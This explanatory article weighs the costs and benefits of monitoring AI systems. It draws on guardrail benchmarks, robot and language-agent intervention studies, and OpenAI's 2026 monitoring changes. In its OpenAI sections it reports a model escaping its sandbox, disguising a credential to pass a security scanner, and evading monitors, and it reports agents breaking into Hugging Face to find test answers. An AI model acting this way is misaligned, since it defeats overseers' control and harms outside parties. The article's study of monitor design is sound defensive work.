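Dividing every term by the number of requests gives the same account per request. The last term covers stalled services, stolen logs and malicious updates. Public incidents show that these happen, but they can't be used to tell how often a typical operator should expect one.

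### Nine correct flags in 5,000

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million requests a year, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 5,000 requests, including 9 of the harmful ones. Only about one flag in 556 is correct, even though the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest system refused.

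Whether this monitor is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful request does and how the operator responds to a flag. Suppose the checks cost $10,000 a year and the operator estimates the expected loss from attacks at $20,000. The operator could pay a reviewer $5 per flag or ban every flagged account without review. We assume each flag comes from a different account, the reviewer is always right, and a wrongly banned customer would have brought in $200.

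| Damage per harmful request | Response to a flag | Harm prevented | Cost of the response | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Second look | $900 | $25,000 | −$54,100 |
| $20,000 | Second look | $180,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| $20,000 | Ban | $180,000 | $998,200 | −$848,200 |
| $10 million | Second look | $90 million | $25,000 | $89.9 million |
| $10 million | Ban | $90 million | $998,200 | $89.0 million |

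With a second look, the monitor pays for itself if a harmful request does more than about $6,100 of damage, compared with about $114,000 if bans are automatic.

For a catastrophic harm, even the bans are better than no monitor. The second look appears better still, but only because we assumed the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly clears one of the nine harmful requests, the loss is $10 million, about ten times the cost of all the bans. The operator could instead suspend each account briefly until two people have reviewed it.

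Assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes is generous, because they would read about 555 false alarms for each real case. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked, even though they had far more real cases to find.

An LLM could screen the flags first. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine real cases, the reviewer gets 258 flags, of which one in 32 is correct. This saves about $23,700 in review time, before the cost of the LLM, but misses one real case. Screening is not worthwhile if that case would do more damage than the screening saves, unless the shorter queue also makes the reviewer more careful.

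A real operator also wouldn't know that there were ten harmful requests, only that it had confirmed nine. Reading 10,000 random unflagged requests would give it a 0.1% chance of finding the tenth. OpenAI has this problem with a monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and tool use. According to IT Brief Australia, the company acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic, although the monitor had found cases that staff would probably have overlooked.

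### What stricter monitoring costs honest users

The operator might look for a monitor that raises fewer false alarms without missing more harm. Kumar and colleagues believe that every such improvement involves a trade-off. They tested 22 guardrail setups on attacks and on harmless prompts, including some that sound dangerous. For the general-purpose LLMs, they compared short instructions with instructions to work through a four-step analysis before giving a verdict. The table gives F1 scores for two of their test sets.

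| Monitor | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Attacks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure filter | 100% | 16.2% | 0.07 s |
| Enkrypt AI's guardrail | 92.0% | 84.3% | 0.05 s |
| Llama Guard | 97.1% | 63.6% | 1.0–1.5 s |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 97.5% | 81.9% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 96.3% | 77.8% | 0.4–0.6 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, four steps | 82.1% | 89.5% | 1.8–1.9 s |
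| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short instructions | 87.3% | 90.6% | 2.2 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four steps | 85.7% | 89.5% | 7.9–8.6 s |

Gemini is the clearest example of the tradeoff. The longer analysis made it better at recognising attacks but worse on harmless prompts, and each check took at least three times as long. If every prompt in the harmless set really was harmless, Gemini wrongly flagged about 7% of them with short instructions and about 30% with the longer analysis.

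Other rows don't fit the pattern. GPT-4o did better than Llama Guard on both sets in about the same time. The longer analysis made both of Claude's scores slightly worse, but raised its score on attacks hidden in very long prompts from 54.6% to 76.9%. A developer can therefore sometimes improve both security and usability by changing the monitor or its instructions.

All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose guardrail is the fastest in the table and scored 100% on the very long attacks. They also built some of the tests, so these results need independent confirmation. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

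Better training of the monitored model can also reduce both problems. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. The overview gives no rates for this comparison.

### Judging an alarm by what it achieves

So far we have assumed that a correct flag prevents the harm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption on simulated robot arms. AI models controlled the arms using camera images and written instructions, and monitors were used to predict when an attempt at a task would fail.

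The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps, then reran the rest of the task several times from each saved state. In some reruns the robot continued the task, and in others it first followed a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, put down anything it was holding and backed away. This let them compare the results of the two responses from the same starting point. They recorded 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, and ran 128,340 reruns.

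In one of the two main conditions, 66 attempts failed. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of these had any saved point from which continuing gave the robot at least an even chance of success. Allowing the recovery routine as well raised that to 34, so an alarm could not have rescued the other 32 with either response. On two deliberately weakened versions of the robot, fewer failures were recoverable with the routine than by simply continuing.

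Next, they calculated what would happen if every alarm stopped the attempt and reset the task. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. Interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded wastes a reset and requires another attempt. The highest false positive rate at which alarms are still worthwhile is therefore

f* = p / (1 − p) × s / c

where p is the share of attempts that fail, s is the average saving per failed attempt, counting missed failures as zero, and c is the cost of a false alarm.

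The researchers set the cost of a reset at ten times that of a typical successful attempt. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had gone too long without moving far enough. Its results work out as follows for 1,000 attempts:

- About 137 attempts fail, and the monitor stops 121 of them early. Each stop saves 0.09 of a reset, or about 11 resets in total.
- The other 863 would succeed, but the monitor interrupts 63 of them. Each interruption costs 1.24 resets, or about 78 in total.

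The monitor caught 88% of failures but still had a net loss of about 67 resets. To break even, it could have raised at most nine false alarms, a rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.0% to 3.3% to break even in the two main conditions.

None of the real monitors was clearly better than never intervening in those conditions. Sending the robot into the recovery routine instead of resetting it cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but still showed no clear benefit. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise losses, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new data in five of eight cases.

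Across 15 comparisons, the real monitors did better on measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts, but their interventions never clearly beat doing nothing. Conventional tests would have hidden this, partly because every failed attempt ran until the time limit. A score that only counted elapsed time could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly without detecting anything useful about the robot.

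The result depends heavily on failures doing little harm. In the simulation, a failed attempt wastes time but breaks nothing. We calculate from the same figures that the monitor in the example would break even if each early stop also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset. The result also depends on failures being fairly rare. On the weakened robots, which failed more often, one type of monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests.

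### How far this applies to language models

Monitors for language agents can fail in the same way. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to predict when an agent would fail. Given one failed and one successful case, it rated the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

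On a set of research questions, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. Another agent, GLM-4.7, did equally well with and without the best intervention. Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference by counting how many failing runs an intervention rescues and how many successful ones it ruins:

change in success rate = failure rate × share rescued − success rate × share ruined

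In a trial on 50 simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failing runs and ruined about 56% of the successful ones. These rates imply a gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate, because there were few successes to ruin. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best clear gain was 2.8 points. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same rates of rescue and ruin would have meant a loss of 22 points.

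Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial like this one before deployment. This precaution takes little effort, but only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without intervention, so the estimate of the share of those that intervention ruined is imprecise.

Intervening can be worthwhile if the monitor predicts the effect of the intervention instead of the chance of failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an agent could continue, give up or hand the task to a stronger model. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of situations and giving up in 48%. A more accurate risk score can't separate these two groups, because either response can be best at the same level of risk.

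The researchers trained a controller on the outcomes of the different responses. In a test on 300 new tasks, it handed over to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, 35% of the time, and the agent succeeded on 45% of the tasks. With a controller that reacted to failure risk, the handover rate was 48% and the agent succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the available intervention was weaker.

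Restarting a language agent is also usually much easier than resetting a robot. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites FailFast–RestartSmart, which restarts runs that look unpromising. The system used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens with a false positive rate of 5%, which would have been too high for the robots. But retrying may help even without a good monitor, so *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing responses with the same number of attempts.

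All these studies measure whether the agent completes its task. A safety monitor may be worth having even if it makes the agent complete fewer tasks, because a missed failure could harm other people. The studies' break-even rates therefore don't apply to safety monitors, but developers should still use the same method of running tasks with and without the monitor. They should count the harm that occurs, as Ray did with planted attacks.

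### OpenAI's case for more monitoring

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring in 2026 after two sets of failures. The first involved an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could publish a result on a public website. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model.

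Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm, because the user can let the session continue. OpenAI described its first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

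To test the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop in its computing environment, but the command timed out and did not run.

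OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is encouraging, but it can't show how much the monitor contributed, because the company also retrained the model and gave users more control.

The second set of failures was more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on other work and was not monitoring every model with access to tools.

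In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because agents had been exploiting internal software and exchanging messages for weeks. However, OpenAI is making the claim in hindsight, about a monitor it expanded after the incident.

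An alert might not have been enough either, since a correct alert that nobody acts on prevents no harm in the accounting formula. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the open internet in late May, and that the June alert did not stop the test.

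OpenAI has since tried to fix its response to alerts as well as its detection. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. That could still be too slow during an attack. The agents extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and had posted login credentials to a shared message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when staff don't respond.

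Such broad monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring system uses about 20% as much computation as the model use it monitors, even though probes screen every token first and escalate only suspicious cases. For an operator who spends $10 million a year running models, that would be $2 million. If the monitor stopped nine harmful actions a year, it would have to prevent an average of more than $220,000 of damage per action to justify the computation alone. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that OpenAI faces harms of at least that size, but most companies that use an office agent probably don't.

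When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended this monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. But it described alignment (training the model to behave as intended) as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an "additional layer". The accounting formula helps explain why alignment comes first. If better training halves the number of harmful actions in the earlier example, the monitor prevents half as much harm at nearly the same cost, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

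Monitoring can also show whether the training worked, a benefit that the formula leaves out. In a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that had become harder to detect, though probably not all of it, because OpenAI's other tests also indicate that Astra is better behaved.

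### Protections that don't have to judge intent

A developer can prevent some harms without deciding whether a request or action is malicious. If the office agent can email only the accountant, a planted instruction to send the invoices to a stranger will fail. As with the daily transfer limit, an attacker can't get around this restriction by rewording the instruction. But employees who occasionally need to email someone else will have to ask for permission.

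Even with this protection, the agent could send the accountant the wrong total or include private information the accountant shouldn't have. The developer could narrow the agent's permissions further, but with too few permissions it wouldn't be much use.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it misbehaves. OpenAI now requires risky code written by models to run in separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions. One layer may not be enough. In the Hugging Face incident, agents without direct internet access found an indirect route through a shared internal service. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that this service had broader access than it needed, and recommends short-lived credentials and strict limits on outgoing connections alongside monitoring.

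Isolation can cause more lost work than monitoring. OpenAI reports that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and in August many of its Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the requirements. A small company that runs an agent in a ready-made sandbox would lose far less work.

A developer can also withhold a capability. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. This means the company doesn't have to recognise every malicious request from the public, which would be difficult because security professionals often ask for the same things as criminals. But it keeps those functions from many honest defenders, and the company has to choose the testers well and protect their accounts.

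Simple instructions can help too. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software in OpenAI's public programming agent cut attempts to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the rate with a more basic setup. Instructions add little to the running cost, but unlike a blocked network connection, they work only if the model follows them.

| Risk | Better first purchase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
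| An agent sends data to a stranger | Narrower permissions | A short list of addresses can decide |
| Code written by a model attacks other computers | Isolation | It limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack |
| A capability could cause mass harm and few people need it | Withholding it from the public | A single miss could be catastrophic |
| A chatbot user hides a harmful request among ordinary questions | Monitoring | Honest users need the same access |
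| A series of permitted actions adds up to something harmful | Monitoring of the whole sequence | No single permission separates good from bad |
| An agent makes small mistakes in files with saved versions | Backups | Undoing a mistake costs less than checking every edit |

These protections also reduce the value of adding a monitor later. If narrower permissions prevented eight of the ten harmful requests in the earlier example, the monitor would stop an average of 1.8 a year instead of nine. If it still raised about 5,000 flags, the damage per harmful request needed to justify it would rise from about $6,100 to about $30,600.
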